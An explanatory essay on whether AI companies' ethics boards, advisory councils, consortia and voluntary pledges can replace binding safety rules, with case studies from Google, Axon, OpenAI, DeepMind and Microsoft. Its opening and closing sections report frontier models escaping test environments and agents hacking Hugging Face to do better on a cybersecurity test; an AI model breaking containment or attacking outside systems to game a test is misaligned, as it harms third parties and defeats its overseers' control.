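# AI industry ethics boards and consortia, and whether they can replace binding safety commitments

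## What AI developers point to when asked to do more on safety

Companies that build advanced AI try to govern their own conduct through ethics boards, safety committees and industry consortia. Some of these bodies consist of outside experts who give advice, some hold legal powers over the company, and others bring competitors together to write shared standards. Companies also make promises directly to governments, and in 2026 several of them agreed to hire outside auditors. Companies can do all of this without legislation, and people have long disputed whether it can replace legislation.

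The dispute intensified in the second half of 2026. In late September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which frontier models (those among the most generally capable of their time) had behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping test environments or hijacking websites. Most had caused no known harm, and some came from tests that the companies had designed to provoke misbehaviour. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the worst incident was one in which hundreds of AI agents hacked an outside company, Hugging Face, to do better on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves".

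The White House took a similar position. On September 29 six developers signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of promises about internal controls, outside auditing and oversight by company boards. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that "super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI of any kind. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, read the accord as making industry self-regulation Washington's official response to the failures. Meanwhile, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were planning their own standards body, without government oversight. So a large AI developer asked at the end of 2026 what more it was doing about safety would mostly have answered with a list of bodies.

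### Six kinds of body and promise

The words "board" and "council" in a name reveal very little about what a body can do. What companies offer falls into roughly six kinds:

- Advisory councils are groups of outsiders whose advice the company is free to ignore. Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of 2019 was one.
- Committees and trusts with formal power can decide something, under the company's charter or under a contract. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for instance, can elect some of Anthropic's directors.
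- An industry consortium is an organisation that several companies fund and join to work on shared problems, such as the Frontier Model Forum of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- Pledges to governments are promises that companies make jointly and in public, usually at a summit or a ceremony. The White House accord is a recent example.
- Outside evaluators examine a company's models or practices, normally at its invitation. Anthropic has commissioned a third-party safety organisation to do this, Mills reported.
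- A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that sets rules for its members and can punish them, often under the eye of a public agency. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, is the one that AI companies want to copy.

An ethics board is a collective body that exists to promote ethical conduct in a company. The term covers both advisory councils and committees with formal power to make decisions, whether or not they have "ethics" in their name.

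These bodies mostly produce voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no penalty of their own if a company breaks them. A company that breaks one can still be penalized under another rule, such as a law against deceiving customers. A binding commitment is an obligation that someone outside the company can enforce under a law, a contract or a settlement with a public authority.

People use "binding" more loosely than this. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories later accepted deadlines, which LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* described as binding, while adding that nobody knew what repercussions, if any, would follow from missing them. Those deadlines are voluntary under the definition above. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that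 would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. By contrast with the deadlines, a company that defied such a regulator would be breaking the law. Congress has not passed any of the bills.

Developers have been making offers of this sort for more than a decade:

- 2014: Google buys the London AI laboratory DeepMind and promises an ethics board as part of the deal.
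- 2016: Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft found the Partnership on AI, a consortium.
- 2019: Google announces its external advisory council and dissolves it about a week later.
- 2020: The Oversight Board, which Facebook created to review its decisions on users' posts, takes its first cases.
- 2022: Nine members of the ethics board at Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, resign over a plan for armed drones in schools.
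- July 2023: Seven companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and four developers found the Frontier Model Forum.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board of directors dismisses Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- May 2024: At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promise to publish safety frameworks, which are accounts of the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do on finding them.
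- August 2026: Leading developers meet at the White House, and a new voluntary framework results, as Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported.
- September 29, 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI sign the White House accord.
- December 3, 2026: The White House announces the first deadlines under the accord, with SpaceX now listed in xAI's place.
- December 31, 2026: Deadline for each signatory to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor.

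The promises have become a good deal more specific since 2014. The penalty for breaking one has changed much less.

### Where an ethics board can sit

How much an ethics board can do depends heavily on its place in the company. In an ordinary company, shareholders own the business and elect a board of directors. The directors set strategy, oversee risks, and appoint the chief executive, whom they can dismiss. The chief executive and other senior managers run the business from day to day. Directors have a legal duty to act in the company's best interest, which can differ from the public's. Many directors work part-time and serve on several boards, so they delegate detailed work to smaller committees, such as those for audit or risk.

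The lowest level at which a company can place an ethics board is inside management. Microsoft put its Aether Committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI, at this level. Google DeepMind did the same with its Responsibility and Safety Council, which recommends whether work on a model should go ahead. Staff committees like these can know a great deal about what the company is building, but they work for the executives they advise, who can overrule them.

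A committee of directors has more authority, because the board can replace the chief executive. The accord relies on such committees for its last layer of oversight, though the wording is soft. Each company "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by January 31, 2027, to review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The arrangement works best where the chief executive and the controlling shareholder are different people. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is both, with a majority of the votes. A committee of Meta's directors may be independent of management on paper, but he can vote its members off the board.

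An ethics board can also be a separate legal entity with a contract, as Meta's Oversight Board is. Meta pays into a trust, the trust funds a company, and the company engages the board's members. Meta has agreed to carry out their rulings on particular posts. But the money comes from Meta, and Wong's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* notes that this puts the board's independence and long-term survival in question.

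Finally, a body can sit above the directors, as a shareholder. Anthropic's trust holds a special class of shares whose only important right is to choose directors. This gives the trustees a lot of power over who makes decisions at Anthropic, but no say in any particular decision. There seems to be a rough trade-off between power and information. A body close to the engineers sees a lot but can stop little, and one at the top that can take drastic action depends on whatever information reaches it.

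### Accountability, and five questions to ask of any body

Most of these bodies exist, at least officially, to make companies accountable. Political scientists commonly define accountability as a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, which can judge that conduct and impose a consequence. A company that publishes a long report on its safety work has explained its conduct, but it is accountable only if some reader of the report can also impose a consequence.

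Each part of that definition can fail separately, and this yields five questions.

1. Who appoints the body? A judge who owes the job to the company, and can lose it for an unwelcome verdict, will find it hard to judge freely. Appointment also settles whose interests count. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety; in his view the dispute over guardrails is about "who writes them", as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him.
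2. What may it see? Nobody can judge conduct they know nothing about. A body that reads only what management chooses to send is judging management's account of events.
3. What can it stop? The most direct consequence is a veto, for example over the release of a model. Few bodies have one.
4. Who hears its findings? A body without a veto can still matter if it reports to someone with more power, such as the directors, a regulator or the public. If its findings go only to the executives whose decisions it reviewed, the matter can end there.
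5. What follows if the company ignores it? The answer may be a fine, a lawsuit, a resignation that makes the news, or nothing.

A good answer to one question can make up for a bad answer to another. For example, the directors of a company listed on an American stock exchange choose its auditors, and the company pays them. That is a real weakness, and the auditors have no power to halt a product or a merger. But they see the books, and their opinion goes to shareholders and the securities regulator. A company that fails to file audited accounts can lose its listing. The system has had famous failures, but few people would say it has no effect.

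The White House accord calls its reviewers "external auditors", but little else about them is certain so far. Zuckerberg said the companies have promised that their directors will review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026), which partly settles who will receive the findings. However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the companies have a date for hiring an auditor but none for the auditor to finish the work. The same five questions apply to every kind of body on the list, including a consortium or a self-regulatory organisation that answers to several companies.

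### Three meanings of "substitute"

The question of whether voluntary bodies can substitute for binding commitments combines three questions, and a body can do well on one and badly on another.

An ethics board is a functional substitute for a binding rule if it has the same effect. For example, it would keep a dangerous model off the market whenever a law would have. The informative cases are those in which safety requires the company to give up something it badly wants, such as revenue or a lead over a rival, because a company needs neither a board nor a law to do what it was going to do anyway. A decade without incident is therefore weak evidence that an ethics board works.

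A political substitute is a measure that legislators accept in place of a law because they believe someone is already handling the problem. It can work without reducing any risk, as long as it looks sufficient for long enough. When a company acts voluntarily to head off a stricter law, this is called regulatory pre-emption (lawyers also use "pre-emption" in a different sense, for federal law overriding state law). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, came close to treating the accord as a political substitute when he declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu took him to mean that the mission was accomplished, but noted that the text leaves room for future "laws or regulations".

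The companies tend to describe their own efforts as stopgaps until rules exist. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both called the accord "a start", and OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the voluntary commitments that developers have adopted among the "building blocks" of a national safety framework. Timing alone makes a fairly strong case for stopgaps. Wong observes that lawmaking is slow partly for a good reason, since legislators have to hear many points of view and answer to voters. Even after passage, most of the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three bills, would not take effect for 18 months.

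Wong worries that voluntary rules meant as a stopgap may last longer than intended. Governments that lack technical expertise may copy the industry's rules into law, along with whatever priorities the companies had when they wrote them. The contents of a weak voluntary code therefore probably matter even if the code is supposed to be temporary.

It is often hard to tell a stopgap from a political substitute while events are still under way. The three companies planning the standards authority first wanted federal oversight, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, and went ahead alone after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. But an industry body without government oversight can also look like an attempt to keep the government out. A company could say "This is a start" whether it wanted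 a law to follow or hoped that none would, so what its lobbyists do once there is a bill is a better guide to its intentions.

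## Advisory councils of outside experts

An advisory council is the easiest ethics body for an AI company to create. The company needs only a few willing experts and an announcement, with no new legal entity or agreement with its rivals. It can even invite severe critics, because it remains free to ignore their advice. Councils are therefore an obvious target for the charge of ethics washing, which means using ethics bodies to look responsible without changing conduct. Google, Axon and OpenAI have each set up a council, with quite different results.

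### How a council works and where it can fail

The work of a council runs through five steps. The company controls every one of them except the fourth.

1. The company picks the members. It may choose people who are unlikely to object to anything, or people so controversial that the council falls apart. The experts it most needs may refuse, if they suspect that it wants their names more than their opinions.
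2. The company chooses the questions. A council can give excellent advice on the wording of a warning while executives decide elsewhere whether to launch the product. Timing matters as well, since a design is cheap to change on paper and expensive to change once engineers have built it.
3. The company supplies the material. Outsiders have only public information and whatever the company shares. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, warn that a company may withhold facts, deliver them late or bury the important ones in a long document, and that it may do so without meaning to mislead anyone.
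4. The council gives its advice. Members who meet a few times a year may not have time to reach a view. If a confidentiality agreement covers what they say, nobody outside the company will know that they objected.
5. The company decides. It can take the advice, take the convenient half of it or go ahead regardless, and it usually owes nobody an explanation.

Failures at the second and third steps are probably the hardest for outsiders to notice, because the council keeps meeting and its members may be satisfied with how the company treats them.

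### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues wrote their paper as a toolbox for companies, and they divide the design of a board into five choices. The paper also covers boards with formal power, so readers can see which powers a company withholds when it asks a board only for advice.

| Choice | Main options | Effect on the board's ability to reduce risk |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Advise the company's leaders; oversee the development and release of models; interpret ethics principles; guard against extreme risks; select company directors | Release decisions are among the best points at which to intervene. Advice does more when it goes straight to the directors and they are willing to act on it. |
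| Legal structure | A separate legal entity with a contract, or a group of employees | A separate entity is more independent. Employees find out more, but managers can fire them. |
| Membership | Who appoints the first members and their successors; how many sit (5 to 22 in practice); how much time they give; what they earn | Bad first appointments can sink a board. Members who choose their own successors keep more independence. Full-time members can go deeper, but are hard to find. |
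| Decision-making | Rules on majorities, quorums and urgent meetings; advice or enforceable decisions | Enforceable decisions would probably achieve more. A very high voting threshold biases a board toward doing nothing. |
| Resources | Money from the company, from a trust that it funds or from philanthropists; information from management or from the board's own inquiries; outside experts | Direct funding gives the company leverage. A board with several sources of information can check one against another. |

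An advisory council combines weaknesses of internal and external oversight bodies. Its members are not employees, so they learn little about what happens inside the company. The council also usually has no separate legal entity or contract behind it, so the company can dissolve it at any time.

Schuett and colleagues point out that even a contract typically does not let a board force a company to follow its decisions. A company that refuses would only have to pay compensation. Rights under company law, such as those attached to a special class of shares, are stronger. An advisory council has neither contractual nor company-law rights, so it relies on informal pressure. Its members can publish their objections or resign, and hope that employees, shareholders or the press take up the matter. How well this works depends on how concerned the company is about bad publicity at the time.

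The paper makes a modest case for ethics boards. It argues that most boards support or duplicate work that another part of the company could do, but that an extra safety net is worth some inefficiency when the stakes are high. Much then depends on whether the members are able and willing to pursue the board's mission, so choosing them is an unusually important first step, and Google did not get past it.

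### Google's council of 2019

Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) introduced the company's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former US deputy secretary of state William Burns, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti and Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics. Google planned to hold four meetings in 2019 on hard questions such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning, and to publish a summary of the discussions. It said nothing about how it would use the advice except that it hoped the effort would "inform" its work.

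Two other appointments caused trouble at once. Kay Coles James was president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and Dyan Gibbens ran a drone company. Google employees petitioned for their removal, and Acquisti resigned publicly in protest. On April 4, about a week after announcing the council, Google ended it before it had met. Google explained in an editor's note at the top of the original blog post that the council "can't function as we wanted".

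Schuett and colleagues see the episode as a failure in how members were appointed, and suggest that companies let a formation committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members. The employees who petitioned thought that choosing members was itself an ethical decision, and that Google had made the wrong one.

Bryson saw it differently. In *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC*, she recalled that Google had already drafted an internal policy on face recognition and wanted the council to spend a whole day of its first meeting looking for flaws in it. The people she had spoken to at Google seemed "profoundly disturbed" by what the technology could do. Google had told the members that it wanted a broad range of people who would criticise it bluntly but could also listen and change their minds. She also argued that technology companies cannot wait for legislation and have to act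 on what they learn in the meantime. If she is right, the protest deprived the public of a serious review of an important policy.

Her account makes it harder to dismiss the council as pure publicity. However, nobody can know whether Google would have changed the policy, and spending a day discussing a document the company had already written is a fairly weak check. Google's own employees, who had no seat on the council, did make the company reverse a decision that spring.

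### Axon's board and the refusal on face recognition

Axon, which makes Tasers and is the dominant supplier of police body cameras in the United States, set up an AI ethics board in 2018 and gave its advisers far more support than Google had. The Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the arrangements in unusual detail. Axon picked the first members, who then suggested others, and by June 2019 there were eleven, with backgrounds in computer science, law, policing and civil liberties. Each could receive $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended. The Policing Project, a nonprofit centre at New York University's law school, prepared the agendas and drafted the reports. Its director, Barry Friedman, sat on the board.

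Axon also made several promises to the board, including to discuss any product that raised ethical concerns with it before launch. Members signed confidentiality agreements that let them speak freely about a technology only once it was public, so they could never speak about a product that Axon didn't release. The board said that Axon answered every request for information, but that members had too little time. Axon's staff filled much of the early meetings with presentations, and in one case members learned about a product only shortly before they were due to discuss it. After complaints, Axon sent briefings in advance and scheduled meetings to fit its product development.

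The board had a legitimacy problem from the beginning. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited declined to join, some because of the confidentiality agreements. In April 2018, about forty organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, argued in an open letter that real-time face recognition on body cameras was unethical under any conditions.

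The board's own conclusion in 2019 was more conditional. It found face recognition too unreliable to justify using it on body cameras, and advised against any deployment until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. The board left open whether deployment could be acceptable even then. It asked Axon to commit not to develop face-matching products, and Axon agreed, according to the Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board*.

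This is probably the best-known success of any advisory council in the AI industry, but Axon may not have given up much. It had told the board that none of its staff were working on a face-matching product at the time. Smith had said the previous August that the technology was not yet accurate enough, according to Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*. So the board may mostly have turned an existing reluctance into a public promise. The promise was still valuable because Axon supplied 47 of the 69 largest American police agencies and, by Smith's later account, agencies wanted the feature. But it only covered what Axon would do "at this time", in Smith's words, quoted in Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025).

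The following year offers better evidence of influence. After the board raised concerns, Axon dropped a new feature that would have let members of the public capture social media posts and send them to the police as evidence. It also accepted nearly all of the board's recommendations on a camera that reads licence plates, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*. The Policing Project staffed the board, so it is not a neutral source on the board's achievements. Still, a company gives up more by withdrawing an existing feature than by agreeing not to build one.

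### The resignations over armed drones

In 2021 Axon brought its ethics board a proposal called Project ION, for a Taser mounted on a drone or robot. The board spent more than a year on it, discussing a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where it might keep an officer from having to fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Policing Project (2023) explains that the majority doubted whether police agencies would enforce the safeguards, or whether Axon could properly vet the drone operators. Knowing that Axon might go ahead anyway, the board also worked out what controls a pilot would need, including a ban on autonomous weapons.

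Later that month a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Smith announced that Axon would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, linked to surveillance cameras. Axon had never presented this use to the board. Friedman, who chaired the board, said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Smith to consult the members before going public, as the company's principles required.

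Most of the board resigned on June 6, almost certainly nine of its twelve members. The Policing Project gives that figure, its *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists nine signatories, and an 8–4 vote a few weeks earlier implies at least twelve members. The Associated Press later counted eight departures, Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gave nine out of 13, and Schuett and colleagues give nine out of 11, which was the size of the board in 2019.

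The resignations and the bad press around them led Axon to pause the drone project immediately, which the vote had not done. But members who have resigned cannot apply that pressure again. In September 2022, Axon opened a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by one of its own executive vice presidents, to advise on "a limited number of products per year". A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the new council, and the old board's reports had disappeared from Axon's website. Axon had meanwhile bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of military drones, and still described less-lethal weapons on robots as a long-term opportunity, although it had not shipped any Taser drones.

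### Face recognition returns

The face recognition promise lasted about three and a half years longer than the board. In December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared people's faces with watch lists of about 7,000 names. The roughly 50 officers who took part were not shown any matches, and police analysed the results later at the station, according to *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald.

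Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, called the trial "early-stage field research" and said it was not a launch. He wrote that Axon had continued laboratory research throughout the pause and that the technology had become much more accurate. He also mentioned "insights" from the new advisory council, but did not say what they were or whether the council had approved of the trial.

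Axon has not shown that the technology had met the conditions the board set in 2019. The company told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people, which is close to the disparity that worried the board. "They found an agency willing to go ahead and they're just going ahead," Friedman said. He wanted Axon to publish its evaluations, and thought that neither the police nor a vendor should be making the decision.

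The law did not stop the trial either. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment on the day the police announced the project, and warned that they did not have approval. The police replied that they had to submit an assessment but did not need permission. Even so, the commissioner was legally entitled to see the assessment, whereas the former board members could only ask Axon to publish its data. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reported that by spring 2026 a system failure had interrupted matching for a week, and that the police were due to report on the trial before taking any further action.

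### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI launched its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI in October 2025 to advise on how ChatGPT affects users' mental health. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* reported eight members, mostly academics in psychology, psychiatry and related fields, though OpenAI's website later listed six. The news report *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* noted that none of the original eight specialised in suicide prevention. OpenAI wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) that members would advise and pose questions, and that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

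OpenAI credits its advisers with some practical help, though with features it wanted to build anyway. Before the council formally existed, several future members advised on which parental controls to build first and on the tone of the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes similar cooperation on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact.

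Sexual content was a harder test for the council. Within hours of its launch, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, a plan OpenAI's staff had not heard about in advance. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises the Wall Street Journal's later reporting on the council's reaction. The members unanimously opposed the plan when OpenAI briefed them in January 2026, though the company had already told them it intended to go ahead. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach".

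The worry about minors was well founded. OpenAI's age-detection system had at times misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million underage users a week, that error rate could lead the system to treat about 12 million of them as adults.

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode indefinitely. It said that it wanted to concentrate on other products and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part, but that the feature was still coming. The council had advised OpenAI to drop the plan, so the company did not follow its advice, although the delay had the same effect for the time being. The council's unanimous objection may have influenced the decision, but outsiders cannot tell, and they know about the objection only because a newspaper reported it.

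### The five questions

A company that appoints an advisory council can also close it. Axon let board members help choose their colleagues, which gave the board some independence, but after members resigned, the company set up a new council on its own terms.

Councils differ most in what they are allowed to see. Google's council never received any material, while Axon's board got whatever it asked for. But councils have no veto, and the Axon members discovered that access to information about one plan is little use if the chief executive announces another. The right to publish its findings was probably the most valuable thing Axon's board had, because it turned private advice into a public promise that journalists could quote against the company six years later. OpenAI has said that it will share what comes out of its council's work, which lets OpenAI choose what to share.

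A company that ignores the advice usually faces no consequences, or at worst a week of bad press. Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the members who left Axon's board, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop". The board had made a similar point in its first report, justifying its existence partly by the absence of government regulation.

Axon's board met twice a year for four years. In that time it changed designs, killed at least one feature and helped keep face recognition off a very widely used police camera, which is a respectable record for a group that met so rarely. Axon's refusal to use face recognition lasted about six and a half years, and for most of that time the company itself considered the technology unready. When Axon changed its mind, it did not need anyone's permission to begin testing, and the people who had set the conditions for testing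 had been gone since 2022.

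## Committees and trusts with formal power over a company

Axon could ignore its advisers because they had no formal power over the company. Some ethics boards get such power from a charter, a contract or a class of shares, and a few can, on paper, block the release of a model or choose the company's directors. Large AI developers have tried several arrangements, from staff committees whose advice executives can overrule to a trust that elects most of a company's board.

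### DeepMind's ethics board and Google's review councils

DeepMind's founders made an ethics board a condition of selling their London laboratory to Google in 2014. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that a confidential agreement also gave the board legal control over any artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work) DeepMind might build. If that report is right, probably no other ethics board in the industry has had more formal power.

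Outsiders could never check on the board because Google did not disclose who sat on it, even though journalists kept asking and Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, had said in 2015 that the names would become public. According to later accounts, Elon Musk hosted a meeting of the board at SpaceX's offices that year, and the board did little or nothing afterwards. Within months, Musk was helping to found OpenAI, a direct competitor.

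DeepMind's founders spent years trying to win legal autonomy from Google. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they wanted a nonprofit-like structure, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology. Google ended the talks that year, and DeepMind's staff learned that a panel of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of their work instead.

The talks failed because DeepMind had less leverage after the sale than before it, when it could still have turned down Google's money. Google now owned the laboratory, covered its losses, and had little reason to give up control of something that was becoming more valuable every year. The founders had a promise, but they needed voting rights that Google could not take back.

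Google DeepMind now relies on internal councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects and models against Google's AI principles, and an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg focuses on extreme risks. When tests suggest that a model is close to a dangerous capability, Google's safety framework calls for councils like these to review the response. The reviewers can see unreleased models and internal test results, which is more than Google showed its external council of 2019, but executives can overrule them. Google's published safety reports on its models leave out the councils' deliberations, so outsiders learn that a review took place but very little about what the reviewers disagreed on.

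### Microsoft's Aether Committee

Microsoft's Aether Committee (AI, Ethics and Effects in Engineering and Research) also sits inside management, but the evidence that it has cost its company money is somewhat better. Since 2017 it has brought together researchers, engineers and lawyers from across Microsoft to advise senior leaders on difficult uses of AI. In 2018 Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped lead it, told an audience at Carnegie Mellon University that the company had given up significant sales on the committee's advice. He said that in other cases Microsoft had made the sale but written limits into the contract, such as a ban on using the product for face recognition.

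Horvitz did not name the customers or the sums. A year later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described two refusals in more detail. A police agency in California had wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras, and Microsoft turned it down because the software would have misidentified women and people from minorities too often. Microsoft also declined to put face recognition on cameras across the capital of a country with a poor record on political freedom. Smith did not publicly credit Aether with either decision, so its role is plausible but unproven.

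Turning away a paying customer is informative because a company would not normally do it for appearances, least of all in private. However, all of the evidence comes from Microsoft's own executives, who chose which stories to tell. The stakes were also limited, since a company as large as Microsoft can lose a few contracts with little effect. Nobody knows what would happen if Aether advised against a product that the company's strategy depended on, and the committee would have no power to enforce its advice.

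### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has both the clearest example of an ethics board with a veto and the best-known example of formal power failing. The company began as a nonprofit, and in November 2023 the nonprofit's directors used their strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, with only a brief public explanation. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. The directors had acted within their legal rights, but they lacked the support of the staff and investors, on whom the company depended.

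OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee the following May. The committee was fairly weak at first, because it could only make recommendations to the full board and its leaders included Altman, who was therefore helping to oversee his own work (OpenAI, 2024). Four months later, OpenAI made it an independent committee that oversees the development and release of models (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Its new chair is Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies machine learning, and Altman is no longer a member.

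The committee got its present powers from a dispute about OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI wanted to convert its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, and its first plan would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing that business. OpenAI's nonprofit is registered in Delaware and works mostly in California, so the attorneys general of both states, who supervise charities, had a say. They declined to object to a revised plan in October 2025 only after OpenAI had accepted a long list of conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contain largely the same ones. Those that matter most for the committee are:

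- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, which also keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee "an effective approval right" over what the company does on safety and security.
- The committee can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
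- Its chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all meetings of the company's board and receives all the information that its directors regularly get.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must leave shareholders' financial interests aside.

This is much more than any advisory council has had. It also goes well beyond the board committees in the White House accord.

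The committee's independence from management is harder to judge. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocacy groups that had opposed the restructuring, audited OpenAI's compliance with the agreements. It found that all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. By its count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two directors who had joined in July ran companies that were large customers. So most of the people who choose the committee's members also govern the business it is supposed to restrain. To address part of this problem, the agreements gave OpenAI a year to find at least one more director who would serve only the nonprofit.

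### Who can enforce the agreements

The California memorandum is between the state's attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit, which also signed for its subsidiaries. They agreed that the Superior Court in San Francisco would resolve any disputes, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent. If OpenAI stripped the committee of its veto, the attorney general could therefore take OpenAI to court. The memorandum gives nobody else that right, so an employee, a user or a company that OpenAI's models had harmed would need another legal basis for a lawsuit. The memorandum sets no fixed fine for a breach.

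Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, gets her power over OpenAI from the state's nonprofit law. She represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's mission names all of humanity as its beneficiary. Jennings told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she would sue if she had to, and that California's attorney general would too. The two offices planned to monitor OpenAI every quarter.

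The nonprofit is the third possible enforcer. It could enforce its contract with the company or replace the company's directors. This is the quickest route, but it requires most of the nonprofit's directors to act against a company they also run.

By the definition used here, the committee's veto rests on a binding commitment. A state can go to court to protect the veto, whereas nobody could do so for the promises Axon made to its board. But the agreements mainly ensure that the committee has this power. They do not require it to halt any particular model, and an attorney general who thought it had approved a dangerous release would have to make a harder argument, such as that the directors had let financial interests influence a safety decision.

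The states are also better equipped to supervise OpenAI's corporate affairs than its models. The memorandum lets California hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only when OpenAI plans something like a change of control or a new mission. For a material change to the committee's authority, the nonprofit only has to give advance notice. This seems to conflict with the promise that the committee "will continue to have" its veto, and a court might have to decide which provision takes precedence.

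Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose. That description of the bargain seems about right. OpenAI accepted real constraints because two public officials could have obstructed something it badly wanted, whereas DeepMind's founders had no such officials on their side.

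### What the committee has done with its veto

Most of what outsiders know comes from a single day of testimony. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" of models. He said that on many other occasions it had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the release, and that he had met no resistance from the company.

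Two formal delays in less than two years show that the committee has some real power, but its extent is difficult to judge because OpenAI has not revealed which models the committee delayed, for how long or on what grounds. An absence of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked for a major sacrifice. A week's delay for another test would disrupt the company little, so stopping a flagship model while a competitor launches its own would be much stronger evidence of the committee's power.

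The contract that grants the approval right is also secret. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never explained publicly what it counts as a matter of "safety and security", so outsiders don't know how far the right extends. *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a Just Security article by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, similarly complains that the committee's decisions are not public. It adds that having the committee did not stop OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution, including from former employees.

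### The committee and the Hugging Face incident

The hardest test so far came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to the police without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, writes that the immediate consequences were limited but would have been much worse if the target had been a hospital or a power grid.

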